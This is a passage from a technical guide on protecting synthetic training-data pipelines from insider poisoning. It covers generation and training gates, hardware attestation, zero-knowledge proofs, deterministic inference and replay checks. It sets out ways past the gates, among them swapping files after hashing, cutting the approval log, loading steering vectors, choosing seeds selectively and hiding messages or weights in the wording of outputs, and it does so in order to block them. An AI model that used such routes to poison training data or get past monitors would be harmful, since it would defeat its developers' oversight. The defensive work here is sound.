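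Ordinary processing causes more trouble than attacks do. Between generation and training, teams remove duplicates, shuffle the records, convert them into tokens and mix them with other data. Each step changes the bytes, so the hash on the receipt no longer matches. One solution is to run these steps inside the training job, after the gate, with code that the gate has also hashed. The other is for each step to issue its own receipt, which links the hash of its input to the hash of its output. This gives the receipt service more to sign, but lets several training runs share the processed data.

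Human-written data has no generator manifest, so it needs another kind of receipt that records its source and who approved it. If the gate skipped such files, the employee could get her 250 records through by labeling them human-written.

### Google's gate for production software

Google has run a gate of the first kind for years. Binary Authorization for Borg controls which software may run on Borg, the system that manages the company's machines. It is meant to stop one employee, or a thief with one employee's account, from acting alone to reach user data. Google described the gate in May 2024 and warned that its practices might change afterwards.

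Each service has a policy, and changing it requires a reviewed code change. By default, the policy requires that Google can trace the program back to readable source code in the company's repository and that the configuration has gone through the same process. Command-line options count as configuration, so nobody can alter them at launch without review.

When someone submits a job, Borg's central controller consults the gate before issuing the certificate that identifies the job to other services. This check applies even if the person is otherwise authorised to start it. A second process checks running jobs at least once a day and notifies the owners of any that violate the current policy.

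In an emergency, a developer can set a flag that overrides the block, but must give a reason. The system records the reason with a snapshot of the code and alerts both the central security team and the team that owns the service. Developers can use the same flag to bypass the gate if it breaks down.

*How Google Does It*, a newer account by Lees and Chuvakin (2025), reports that Borg launches more than four billion containers a week. Google first ran its policies in a mode that only reported violations, and the operations team spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. Google now usually enforces policies on new projects after a brief trial. The account still advises newcomers to begin in reporting mode, to find out which existing jobs a policy would block.

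These are Google's descriptions of its own system, and they include no figures on how many attacks it has stopped. They show that checking every job when it starts is practical at a far larger scale than 334 generation jobs.

Two features would need to change for a data generator. Google reserves its strictest rules for services that can access user data or other sensitive information. A generator may handle neither, so a developer should apply those rules to any job whose output can enter training. Google also says that human review before deployment doesn't suit some work, including iterative development of machine-learning code, and that it uses "alternative controls" there. It doesn't describe these controls, although this work is the most similar to tuning a generator's prompts.

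### A proposed gate for models and data

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate for language models that checks signed claims about each artifact before training, fine-tuning and deployment. The claims cover the data and code behind the artifact, the software environment, the settings and the results of security scans. Each claim is tied to the artifact's content hash, so nobody can attach it to a different file.

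Their gate has three possible outcomes: allow, quarantine and block. In their example, a team downloads an unsigned model from a public site, in a file format that can run code when it loads. The gate quarantines the model and records what is missing and how to fix it. If a trial run in a sealed environment then shows the model contacting outside machines, the gate blocks it.

Quarantining batches before training would be useful. If the receipt service crashed and batch 212 has no receipt, the batch can wait while somebody investigates. But if batch 17 has a receipt that doesn't match its data, the gate should block the batch outright.

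Tan and colleagues present a design but no results. They plan to measure how long the checks take, how often the gate stops harmless artifacts and how often people grant exceptions. The rate of exceptions may matter most in practice, since frequent false alarms lead people to ask for them. They acknowledge that subtle backdoors may need other tests.

### Ways past the gates

The job can load a different file from the one the gate checked. Suppose the gate hashes the weights in a shared folder, which takes about nine minutes on a single processor. Once the gate has finished with the first file, the employee can replace it, and the job will load her version. If the job finds components by a movable tag such as "latest", she can make the switch faster by redirecting the tag after the gate has looked it up. Copying the components into protected storage before hashing them prevents both attacks,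 provided the job can read only from that storage.

The same check has to run before each of the 334 jobs, or an upgrade partway through the run would go unnoticed. Hashing the weights takes nine minutes per job, which would add about 50 hours to the run. The parallel hashing described earlier takes about 12 seconds per job, which would add a little over an hour.

The gate should also block jobs when it can't reach the log of approvals. Engineers often program a check to let jobs through in that case, so that a fault in the log doesn't stop all work, but then an employee who can overload the log or cut its connection can start any generator she likes. Google's emergency flag makes sense for a service such as a search engine, where millions of people may be waiting for repairs, but few people suffer if a generation job starts three hours late. To get through short outages, the gate can keep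 signed copies of approvals, with each copy expiring after a day. It may then accept a withdrawn approval until the copy expires.

In a real emergency, for example when a deadline is close and the only reviewer who knows the system is ill, the developer can allow an unapproved generator to run but mark its receipts as unapproved. The records stay in quarantine until the generator has passed the differential test and two people have signed. This is stricter than Google's procedure, in which the emergency version goes straight into service and the security team reviews it afterwards. The stricter rule makes sense here because removing bad records from a trained model may mean retraining it, while engineers can replace a bad program the next day.

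The administrator of the gates is harder to guard against because he could turn off a check, add his own key to the list of trusted signers or delete log entries. SLSA acknowledges that even its Build Level 3 doesn't cover a malicious insider who runs the build platform. It suggests requiring two people to agree on each change to the rules that a verifier enforces. Lees and Chuvakin recommend keeping the policy, the approvers' keys and the signed approvals in three separate projects, so that control of one doesn't give control of the others.

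In the example, different people should administer the two gates, so that an administrator who lets an unapproved generator run can't also alter the training gate. Both gates should send their logs, as they work, to a third system where neither administrator can delete anything. Bypassing the gates would then require two people to cooperate or one to leave evidence. These measures can't stop someone who owns the whole infrastructure and is willing to be found out.

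### What the running process has loaded

A hash identifies the bytes in a file, but the records come from a process running in memory. Even if the files on disk keep their approved hashes, the process might load different weights from the ones the gate checked. It might also load the right weights and then add a second LoRA adapter, or a steering vector like the one that created the chess-cheating teacher in the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues.

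The easiest improvement is to hash the weights as the software reads them into memory. The loader passes each piece through the hash function and starts the model only if the final value matches the manifest. This removes the delay between check and use, and any developer can do it with existing tools. But someone with full control of the machine can replace the loader with one that reports the approved hash while loading different weights.

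Hardware attestation makes this substitution harder. Some processors can run a virtual machine in encrypted memory that the computer's owner cannot read or alter. At launch, the processor hashes the software inside and signs the hash with a key that can be traced to the manufacturer. Another computer can verify the signature before it sends the virtual machine any secrets. Recent NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs) extend this protection to the chips that run the model.

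The GPU's own report doesn't cover the model's weights or prompts. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes the report as 64 entries with hashes of components such as firmware and configuration, which a verifier compares with a list of permitted values. A developer therefore needs the processor to measure the operating system and the loader, and the loader to hash the components in the manifest. If somebody changes the loader, the processor's measurement changes.

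Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnclaveX* that an administrator of Kubernetes, a common system for managing containers, can still open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine with full privileges. In their design, an operating system component hashes the running application and signs the result, and a separate service releases the decryption keys only if the hash matches a policy. In the running example, the developer could encrypt the weights and release their key only to the approved serving software, so an administrator who started another program in the same machine would not receive it.

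The cost of this protection depends heavily on the set-up:

| Measurement | Hardware | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Schambach and colleagues, 8-billion-parameter model, 128 tokens in and out | One H200 GPU | 35% to 63% |
| Asad and Grunseid, large model, 512-token outputs | Eight B200 GPUs | 10% |
| Asad and Grunseid, same model, 2,048-token outputs | Eight B200 GPUs | 1% to 4% |
| Asad and Grunseid, training a model of about 40 billion parameters at 16-bit precision | Eight B200 GPUs | 10% to 13% |

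Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, attribute performance losses of 30% to 40% mainly to software not adapted to the protected mode. Their headline figure for a good configuration is a loss of 1% to 3%. The generator in the example produces records of about 500 tokens, which is closer to their 512-token test, so it might lose around a tenth of its speed. Both authors work for Confidential.ai, whose name suggests a commercial interest in the result, but they report the unfavourable cases. Schambach and colleagues found that their extra check of the application added no measurable slowdown beyond that of the protected mode itself.

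Large training runs, however, use many machines, and the protected mode blocks the direct transfers between GPUs and the network that make such runs fast. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the effect on speed.

The hardware is also new. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the protected mode on H100 GPUs leaves the GPU's memory and the links between GPUs unencrypted, which the next generation corrects. In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed an attack called TEE.fail. According to SecurityWeek, they placed a device between the processor and its memory and extracted the keys that sign attestations. With those keys, an attacker can run a model without protection and still present a valid attestation. The attack requires physical access to the machine, and Intel (2025) considers such attacks outside what its product protects against. The employee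 in the example probably can't enter the data centre, but the attestation is much weaker evidence for a developer who worries about the staff there.

### Proofs of the computation

Zero-knowledge proofs can be used to check the computation without relying on a chip maker. The developer publishes a commitment, a short value that, like a hash, ties the developer to specific model weights. After the computation, a program produces a proof that the output follows from those weights and a given input. Anyone can verify the proof within seconds without learning anything about the weights.

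Producing the proof takes the most computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews the published systems. One takes 803 seconds on one GPU to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model processed 2,048 tokens correctly, or about 0.39 seconds per token. At that rate, the 500 million tokens in the example would take about six years of GPU time, and the 70-billion-parameter model would need several times more. Many GPUs could share the work, but it would probably cost far more than generating the data. One company claims 53 tokens per second with a 31-billion-parameter model, which would cut the time to about 110 GPU-days. Xia and colleagues note that this figure comes from a vendor's blog post and has not been peer reviewed.

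The measured provers convert the model's numbers to integers or fixed-point values before generating a proof. The proof therefore applies to the converted model, whose output may differ slightly from the original's.

A proof of training could replace the training gate's check and remove the need to trust the gate. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) commits to a Merkle tree with one entry per training example before training starts. Each training step then comes with a proof that its examples belong to the tree and that the software updated the model by the declared rules. A record added later isn't in the tree, so the proof fails. If the tree's root matches the approved batches, the proofs show that the model learned from those records and no others.

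Akgül and colleagues report 17 to 31 seconds of proving time per step for LoRA fine-tuning. Xia and colleagues could not find the size of the base model in that paper, so the figure is hard to interpret. *VeriLoRA* (2025), which also covers only LoRA, takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove each step for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. One pass over the million records, at 64 per step, would take 15,625 steps, and the proofs would take 22 to 45 days on one GPU.

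*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) says that when training updates all the weights, proving the whole process takes too much computation to be practical. In its alternative, the trainer commits to the finished model, an auditor then chooses some texts, and the trainer proves how well the model scores on them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the parts of the proof that the prototype covers take 131 seconds, however long the training lasted. The proof can check a claim about performance, but it doesn't show which records the model learned from. A model trained on 250 extra poisoned records could have the same score.

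For now, a developer can hash at load time everywhere and use hardware attestation for generation, where a 70-billion-parameter model fits on one machine. Proofs are an option only for small LoRA runs, if at all.

### A substitution drill

A developer can find out whether the gates work by making harmless changes on purpose, one at a time, and recording which gate refuses. Tan and colleagues' evaluation plan is a good model for the record. For each scenario, they intend to note which check was triggered, what evidence it left and whether the gate allowed, quarantined or blocked the artifact. For the running example, the expected results are:

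| Change | What should refuse | Evidence in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Edit one word of the template after approval | Generation gate | Template hash d27e… instead of 91c0… |
| Lower the quality threshold through a launch option | Generation gate | Option missing from the manifest |
| Request medical records with the customer-service approval | Generation gate | Dataset not covered |
| Disconnect the approval log and let stored copies expire | Generation gate | No current approval |
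| Replace a weight file in the protected storage | Loader | Hash of the loaded bytes differs |
| Append a record to a finished batch | Training gate | Data hash differs from receipt |
| Add a file without a receipt | Training gate | No receipt |
| List one batch twice | Training gate | Duplicate batch number |
| Withdraw the generator's approval after the run | Training gate | Approval no longer valid |
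| Add a trusted key with one person's signature | Change control for the gates | Second signature missing |
| Load a steering vector into the running server | Possibly nothing | Possibly none |

Changing one thing at a time matters because a gate may stop at the first mismatch. If the tester edits the template and the threshold together, the log may show only the template mismatch, leaving the check on launch options untested. The drill also needs an unaltered job that should pass, since otherwise a broken gate that refuses every job would appear to work.

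The training gate needs its own version of the first test, because the generation gate should stop the edited template before it produces any records that could reach the training gate. The tester can generate a small batch with the edited template on an isolated machine, have a receipt issued that names the unapproved manifest, and submit the batch for training. The training job should be a dummy in case the training gate lets the batch through.

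Someone who does not administer the gates should choose the changes and the day of the drill. The developer should repeat the drill after every update to the gates and whenever the manifest gains a new kind of component.

Adding a steering vector is the change most likely to get through. The vector is added after the generation gate has finished, the weight files stay the same, and the resulting records have valid receipts. Hardware attestation may miss it too, because the processor measures the software at launch and the approved serving software may accept steering vectors while it runs. If the drill confirms this, the developer should remove support for steering vectors from the serving software, have the new version tested and approved, and try the same change again.

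## Making generation runs repeatable

A steering vector loaded after the last check can go undetected by every check, but it still changes the generated text. A developer could detect it by running the approved generator again on the same inputs and comparing the records. This works best if the approved generator produces exactly the same text both times. With ordinary serving software it often doesn't, even with identical weights, prompts and random seeds.

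### How rounding changes the text

Computers round a model's numbers to a few significant digits after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 1,230, 4 and 4. Going from left to right, it gets 1,234, rounds this to 1,230, and gets 1,230 again after adding the second 4. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, includes a short program that adds eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different totals.

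A model's calculations are largely long sums, which the GPU divides among its cores. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains how the division depends on the amount of work. With only one request, the software might split a sum of four numbers between two cores, which compute a + b and c + d and then combine the results. With four requests, every core has enough work, so each sum stays on one core, which adds the four numbers in sequence.

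The GPU batch (the requests the GPU handles together) is usually far smaller than the 3,000-record batches that have receipts. On a shared server, its size depends on other people's traffic. In the running example, the size also changes whenever a short answer finishes before a long one.

A GPU that repeats one matrix multiplication 1,000 times gives identical results, so Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that runs differ because cores finish in an unpredictable order. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found truly random results only in some models with weights compressed to integers, where the software adds partial results in whatever order they arrive. All other models repeated their results bit for bit, even on two different cards of the same type, when the GPU type, the software versions, the batch size and the division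 of the model among GPUs stayed the same.

Software upgrades can change a model's internal values. Cankaya found that these values differed by 1% to 5% between versions 11.8 and 12.1 of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs. Between versions 12.8 and 12.9, they did not change on the A100 GPUs in the test.

Most rounding errors don't affect the text, because one candidate for the next token is usually much more likely than the others. But if the top two are almost tied, a tiny error can reverse their order, and the model then continues from a different token. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and again under varying load. The two versions of an answer typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, but quickly diverged after the first difference.

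Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The lab set the temperature to zero, which removes sampling randomness by making the model always choose the most likely token. The model still produced 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

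### Calculating in a fixed order

The lab's remedy is a set of batch-invariant kernels. A kernel is a small program that runs on the GPU. A batch-invariant kernel adds the numbers for each request in the same order regardless of batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Repeatable runs are slower because the software can no longer choose the fastest method for each batch size. In the lab's speed test, an 8-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short answers in the normal mode. The first repeatable version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel cut this to 42 seconds, which is 62% longer than the normal mode.

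SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, added a repeatable mode within weeks. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that this mode made jobs take 34% longer on average with the two faster attention kernels. In a 50-trial test, one prompt gave 18 different outputs in the normal mode and one in the repeatable mode. Gond and colleagues measured a 24% to 36% drop in throughput on large offline jobs, equivalent to 32% to 56% more time.

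LMSYS also had to replace the sampler, the part that picks tokens at random when the temperature is above zero. The usual sampler was not repeatable when requests shared a GPU batch. The new one generates its random numbers from each request's own seed, so the same input and seed always give the same answer. At first the mode supported only dense models (those that use all their weights for every token) on one or two GPUs.

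vLLM, another widely used serving program, has a similar mode, still in beta. An earlier edition of vLLM's *Batch Invariance* restricted it to two recent series of NVIDIA GPUs. The current documentation adds older NVIDIA chips and some from AMD and Intel, and lists dozens of tested models, including the Llama 3.1 series. It warns of a possible slowdown but gives no figure. Developers switch the mode on with an environment variable, which the manifest has to list. Otherwise the generation gate, which starts jobs with an empty environment, would turn repeatability off without anyone noticing.

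Turning on the repeatable mode doesn't guarantee identical results. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested four repeatable set-ups of vLLM and SGLang by comparing the scores a model gives to all possible next tokens. They varied the GPU batch, how the software divides a long prompt, and whether it reuses stored results from earlier requests. They also compared the scores from when the model writes an answer token by token with the scores from when it reads the finished answer in one pass.

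On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four set-ups matched bit for bit in all 784 comparisons. On Gemma 3 4B, all four had mismatches in every category, and when only the GPU batch varied, 193 to 256 of 296 pairs matched. Qin and colleagues don't treat every mismatch as a bug, and a slightly different score doesn't always change the text. Their program, Vosti, matched every time and has a machine-checked proof, though the proof still relies on some components, such as the compiler. Vosti generates tokens faster than vLLM's repeatable mode but more slowly than SGLang's. Their definition of determinism requires the output to be the same every time but doesn't require it to be correct.

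A developer should therefore test repeatability with the actual generator by producing 3,000 records twice, changing the GPU batch size and the order of requests between runs. If all 3,000 match, the developer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than one record in 1,000 would differ because of these changes (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%).

### Models that need several GPUs

The 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 GB and an H100 GPU has 80 GB of memory, so the model has to be split across several H100s. The usual method is tensor parallelism, in which each GPU holds a slice of every layer and the software adds the GPUs' partial results. Changing the number of GPUs changes the order of those additions.

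Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, ran mathematics problems under up to 12 combinations of batch size and GPU count. Batch-invariant kernels alone gave seven or eight different answers per problem on average. These kernels kept the answers constant across batch sizes on one or two GPUs, but not on four or eight. Zhang and colleagues then wrote kernels that add numbers in the same tree-shaped order within and between GPUs. With these, every combination gave the same answer, but generation took 22% to 63% longer than the normal mode.

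A developer who always uses the same number of GPUs doesn't need that full guarantee. vLLM now fixes the order in which it adds results from different GPUs, except for data of certain sizes. This exception doesn't affect its tested models. The manifest should give the number of GPUs, and the developer should run the repeatability test with that number.

### Cheaper ways to repeat a run

CoRun, a system by Zhao and colleagues, avoids most of the slow kernels. It processes each prompt alone. While the model writes its answers, CoRun fills empty places in the GPU batch with dummy requests, which keeps the batch size constant so that the fast kernels always add numbers in the same order. On three large models, it achieved 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant kernels. CoRun doesn't guarantee the same text if the hardware, kernel version, number format or GPU count changes.

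Gond and colleagues built LLM-42, which generates tokens at full speed and then recomputes them in groups of fixed size. If a token differs, the system returns to the last matching one and continues from there. It does this extra work only for requests that need repeatable output, which helps a chat service more than a generator whose million records all need it. Even when every request required repeatable output, LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's repeatable mode in all but one of the tests.

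Cankaya proposes keeping the normal kernels and recording the batch size at every step, which lets a checker recreate the same conditions and barely slows the production run. If the software mixes reading prompts with writing answers, the log must also include each request's state and length. In Cankaya's tests, the content of the other requests never affected the result, so a checker could recompute one record alongside dummy requests of the right length. Cankaya also built an emulator that reproduces a small model's calculations on an ordinary processor, matching several types of NVIDIA GPU bit for bit. This would let a checker work without the original hardware, but much more slowly.

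The overhead of fixed-order calculation may also fall. Cankaya reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, claims minimal overhead for the batch-invariant kernels used for its V4 model.

### Three levels of repeatability

How much a checker can conclude from a rerun depends on how closely an honest rerun would match:

| Level | What a successful comparison shows | What can escape notice | Cost |
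|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-identical output | The rerun reproduces this exact record | Faults that affect both runs | Often 20% to 60% more time with fixed-order kernels, or detailed logs |
| Nearly identical tokens | The approved model and prompt probably wrote this record | Deliberate choices between almost tied tokens | Fixed versions and recorded seeds, with little loss of speed |
| Same distribution | Two large sets of records are alike on average | A few altered records | Enough stored or fresh records for a statistical test |

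With bit-identical output, a checker only has to compare the records' hashes. At the middle level, the checker has to accept some differences, and an attacker can hide changes among them. Cankaya cites research on hiding messages in variation that people attribute to rounding. Scoring records that don't match exactly is a problem for the replay itself.

If a rerun matches the original run only in distribution, the checker can detect that the generator now refuses twice as often, but not that somebody replaced 250 records in a million.

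Bit-identical output is worth the slowdown when the records will train a model that many people use and the change author can reach the production system. The delay matters less than it would for a chatbot, because no user is waiting for each answer. If the million records take ten hours in the normal mode, SGLang's average slowdown adds about three and a half hours. The employee doesn't need the repeatable mode while she tries out different wordings, because nobody will train on those drafts. She should switch it on before the differential test, because switching it on afterwards would mean repeating the test.

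Repeatable generation also lets the differential test compare records exactly when a change should have no effect. A CUDA update is harder to approve this way because it may change the rounding and therefore many of the records. The harness must then use its statistical comparison instead.

*Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) deals with a related problem, in which two programs each repeat their own output exactly but their outputs differ. A checker who wants an exact match should therefore use the serving software listed in the manifest, not an independent replacement.

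### Keeping what a rerun needs

The manifest fixes the hardware type and software versions, but a rerun also needs a log of events during the original run. The store of saved search results has to include each query, the position of each result in the prompt, and any failed searches. If a search timed out and the model wrote its answer without the page, a rerun in which the search succeeds will produce a different record. During a rerun, the generator should read from this store and have no network connection.

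Models that filter the records need the same treatment as the main model. Suppose a quality filter keeps records that score at least 0.8. The same text might score 0.8001 in one GPU batch and 0.7999 in another, so a rerun could drop a record that the original run kept.

Deduplication can depend on the order in which records arrive. Suppose record B is very similar to both A and C, but A and C differ enough to count as distinct. If the software processes A first, it keeps A and C and drops B, but if it processes B first, it keeps only B. Sorting the records by number before deduplication gives the same result every time.

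The order of the steps also affects which records remain. Suppose records A and B are duplicates and only A fails the quality filter. Filtering first leaves B in the dataset, but deduplicating first may drop B and keep A, which the filter then removes, leaving neither. The developer should fix the order of the steps in the orchestration code and log the record number and reason for each removal.

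### Choosing the seeds

If the employee can choose the seeds, she can steer the data even with the approved generator. Suppose that generator recommends a certain brand in 1% of its answers to suitable questions. She can run it privately, try different seeds for each question until the brand appears, and submit those seeds with her job. This takes about 100 tries per record, so 250 records take about 25,000 answers, or 12.5 million tokens, which is only 2.5% of the production run.

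All 250 records would be genuine outputs of the approved generator. The manifest would match, and a rerun with the recorded seeds would reproduce every word. The deception is in the selection, which a rerun can't reveal. The employee therefore must not choose the seeds, and the generator should compute each one by a fixed rule:

seed = SHA-256(H, R, i, a)

H is the manifest hash, R is a random value that nobody knew before the approval, i is the record's number, and a is the attempt number, which goes up by one each time the orchestration code retries. The software joins the four values in a fixed format and uses as many digits of the result as the sampler accepts.

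Including the manifest hash gives every version of the generator its own seeds. The record number lets a checker recompute record 48,001 without generating the 48,000 before it, if the sampler ties its randomness to the request, as those of SGLang and CoRun do. This number has to come from the record's place in the approved list of inputs, because if it came from the order of arrival, the employee could rearrange the inputs until she got the seeds she wanted.

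Without R, she could work out all the seeds before submitting her change. She could then use invisible spaces again to make 1,000 variants of the template and submit the best one. This gives her less control than choosing each seed, because every variant changes all the seeds at once. With 250 suitable questions, she would expect the brand to appear two or three times by chance, and about nine times in the best of 1,000 variants. Drawing the random value R after the approval removes this advantage too.

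The generation gate can draw R once both approvers have signed, and enter it in the approval log before the first job starts. All 334 jobs use this value, including any that restart after a crash. If each restart used a new value, somebody could keep crashing a job until its records looked favourable. The gate's administrator might also draw several values in secret and log only the best. To prevent this, the developer can take R from a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes random numbers at regular times, using the first number published after the second signature.

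### Serving faults that last for weeks

Faults in serving software can alter the generated text even without an attack. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that degraded answers from several Claude models in August and early September 2025.

On 5 August, Anthropic's systems began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. The mistake affected about 0.8% of the model's requests at first. A routine change to the distribution of traffic on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. The company deployed a fix on 4 September, but it didn't reach every platform until 18 September.

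The second fault came from a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. From 25 August, it occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that didn't belong, so an English answer might contain Thai characters. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The third was a bug in the compiler for the same chips, which a software update exposed. A shortcut for finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong ones, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the result. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

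Anthropic says its evaluations missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. In the running example, a fault affecting 0.8% of requests would damage about 8,000 records, and one affecting 16% would damage 160,000, though the hash of the weights could still match throughout.

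A rerun on the approved set-up would reveal a fault that affected only the original run, such as a server with the wrong configuration. It could miss the compiler bug if the checker used the same compiler and batch size, since both runs might then contain the same mistake. Fixed-order calculation makes such a mistake easier to reproduce and study but doesn't correct it.

Anthropic's remedies include running quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. With repeatable generation, the earlier check that inserts test inputs into production can be exact. After people have read a sample of the records from the differential test for obvious faults, the harness stores the records. It then adds 20 of the test's inputs, with their original seeds, to each job of 3,000 and removes the resulting records before training. Any difference between those records and the stored text stops the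 run. A fault that affects 16% of requests would have a 97% chance of showing up in a single job. For a fault that affects 0.8%, the chance would be 15% in a single job and 96% over 20 jobs.

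## Replaying a sample of production records

In replay, an independent team regenerates a sample of production records with the approved generator and compares the results with the stored text. This checks the production records directly, whereas the test inputs that the harness inserts into a production run show only how the generator treats those inputs. The other records could still differ from what the approved generator would write, especially if someone has altered the serving software to recognise the test inputs.

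### Drawing and recomputing the sample

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, describe a replay system for a different threat. Their attacker controls a company's model servers and smuggles out the weights by hiding them in the wording of ordinary answers. The company logs every input, output and seed in a file that nobody can edit afterwards. An isolated server recomputes a random selection, and the security team investigates large discrepancies. In the running example, the procedure would be:

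1. The receipt service signs the receipts for all 334 batches, and the storage stops accepting changes. The data is now sealed.
2. A team that neither proposed the change nor runs the generator draws record numbers at random, using a random value that nobody knew before the sealing.
3. On its own machines, the team loads the generator by its manifest hash and recomputes the sampled records with their original seeds.
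4. It scores the differences between the recomputed and stored records.
5. It compares the scores with limits that it set before the draw, and signs the result. The training gate requires a signed pass.

Rinberg and colleagues assume that the attacker can't find out which answers the checkers will pick, since an attacker who knew could tamper only with the others. They need this secrecy because a chat service sends out answers all day. Training data doesn't have to be used as soon as it is generated, so the team can seal it first and then publish which records it has drawn for checking.

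The team should compute each seed from the approved rule and compare it with the log. *Break Step* (2026) describes how vLLM uses the same random numbers for every request if a developer passes it one seed for a whole list of prompts. The random numbers then favor the same tokens in record after record, and repeated fine-tuning on such data reinforces the bias. Replay alone would miss this problem, because each record would still replay perfectly with its logged seed.

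The checking machines need strong protection, because someone who controls both them and the production servers can make any record pass, but they don't have to be fast. Rinberg and colleagues suggest cutting them off from the network almost entirely, or running a copy of the code on them from before a known break-in.

### Reading a record instead of rewriting it

Regenerating each record would reveal little, because the texts can diverge after a single different token. The team can instead give the model the prompt together with the finished record. In a single pass, the model computes which token it would have generated at every position, given the record's preceding tokens, so a mismatch at one token does not affect the check of the next. This also takes less compute than generating the record again. For short texts, Rinberg and colleagues put the difference at a factor of three to five.

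If runs are bit-identical, the team can skip scoring and fail any record with even one different token. *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (Chong, Ohsaki and Ng, 2025) proposes this exact comparison for identical hardware and software, with checkers regenerating short, randomly chosen segments. Llama 3 took 32.13 seconds to generate a 792-token answer and 2.59 seconds to regenerate its last 50 tokens. But that check covers only those 50 tokens, so a reading pass suits the example's short records better.

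Exact comparison with a reading pass works only if the model rounds its numbers the same way when it reads as when it writes. Qin and colleagues found that some repeatable set-ups round differently in the two cases. A developer with such a set-up can regenerate the sampled records token by token, which is slower but still practical for a sample.

### Scoring records that almost match

With ordinary serving software, even genuine records contain a few tokens that differ from the checker's. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) introduces a score, Token-DiFR, that separates these small accidental differences from real changes.

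The score builds on the way vLLM picks tokens. For each possible next token i, the model computes a number ℓᵢ, called a logit, which is higher for likelier tokens. The software draws a random number gᵢ from the seed, multiplies it by the temperature T and adds it to the logit:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ

The token with the highest total wins. The random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, which makes each token win as often as its probability says it should. Since the checker knows the seed, it can reproduce the same random numbers. If the record contains token t, the score for that position is

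score = min(highest z − zₜ, Δ).

The score is zero if the checker would have picked the same token, and otherwise grows with the token's distance from the checker's choice. It is capped at Δ so that a few extreme values don't dominate the average. Tokens that the sampling settings exclude also score Δ.

Suppose a record reads "Take the tablet with …", the temperature is 1 and Δ is 5. With invented numbers for four possible continuations:

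| Next token | Logit | Random number | Total | Score if the record contains this token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| food | 4.0 | 0.20 | 4.20 | 0 |
| water | 3.9 | 0.28 | 4.18 | 0.02 |
| milk | 1.0 | 1.50 | 2.50 | 1.70 |
| alcohol | −3.0 | 0.10 | −2.90 | 5 (7.10 before the limit) |

"Water" loses so narrowly that rounding could have reversed the result. "Milk" has a probability of about 2.5%, so a checker without the seed would have to accept it as an ordinary random choice, but one with the seed can see that it should have lost by a wide margin.

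A single token's score is weak evidence, so the checker averages the scores of many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest runs. The checker can compute those averages from the records that the approved generator wrote in the differential test.

### Results of the DiFR experiments

Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 2,000 chat prompts and answers of up to 512 tokens. Their honest configurations used the approved settings on two types of GPU, on one GPU or four, and with a second serving program. In each altered configuration they changed one thing: they compressed the weights to 4 bits, compressed the stored attention data to 8 bits, raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, or used the wrong seed. For Llama 3.1 8B, on the same type of GPU as the checker, they found:

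| Configuration | Tokens that match the checker's choice | Tokens that the settings exclude | Average score of the remaining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 99% | 0.04% | 0.00 |
| 8-bit attention data | 97% | 0.29% | 0.01 |
| 4-bit weights | 92% | 0.92% | 0.04 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 97% | 0.85% | 0.00 |
| Wrong seed | 76% | 0.04% | 0.51 |

Karvonen and colleagues report over 98% agreement between honest runs, except for Qwen3-30B-A3B with the second serving program, where it fell to 95%. Counting matches is a crude test because most positions in a text leave little choice of token, and about three quarters of the tokens matched even with the wrong seed. The size of the gaps separates the configurations more clearly.

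A sample from the model with 4-bit weights scored higher than an honest sample more than 99.9% of the time with 300 tokens, which is less than one record in the running example. Detecting the compressed attention data usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, or two to ten records.

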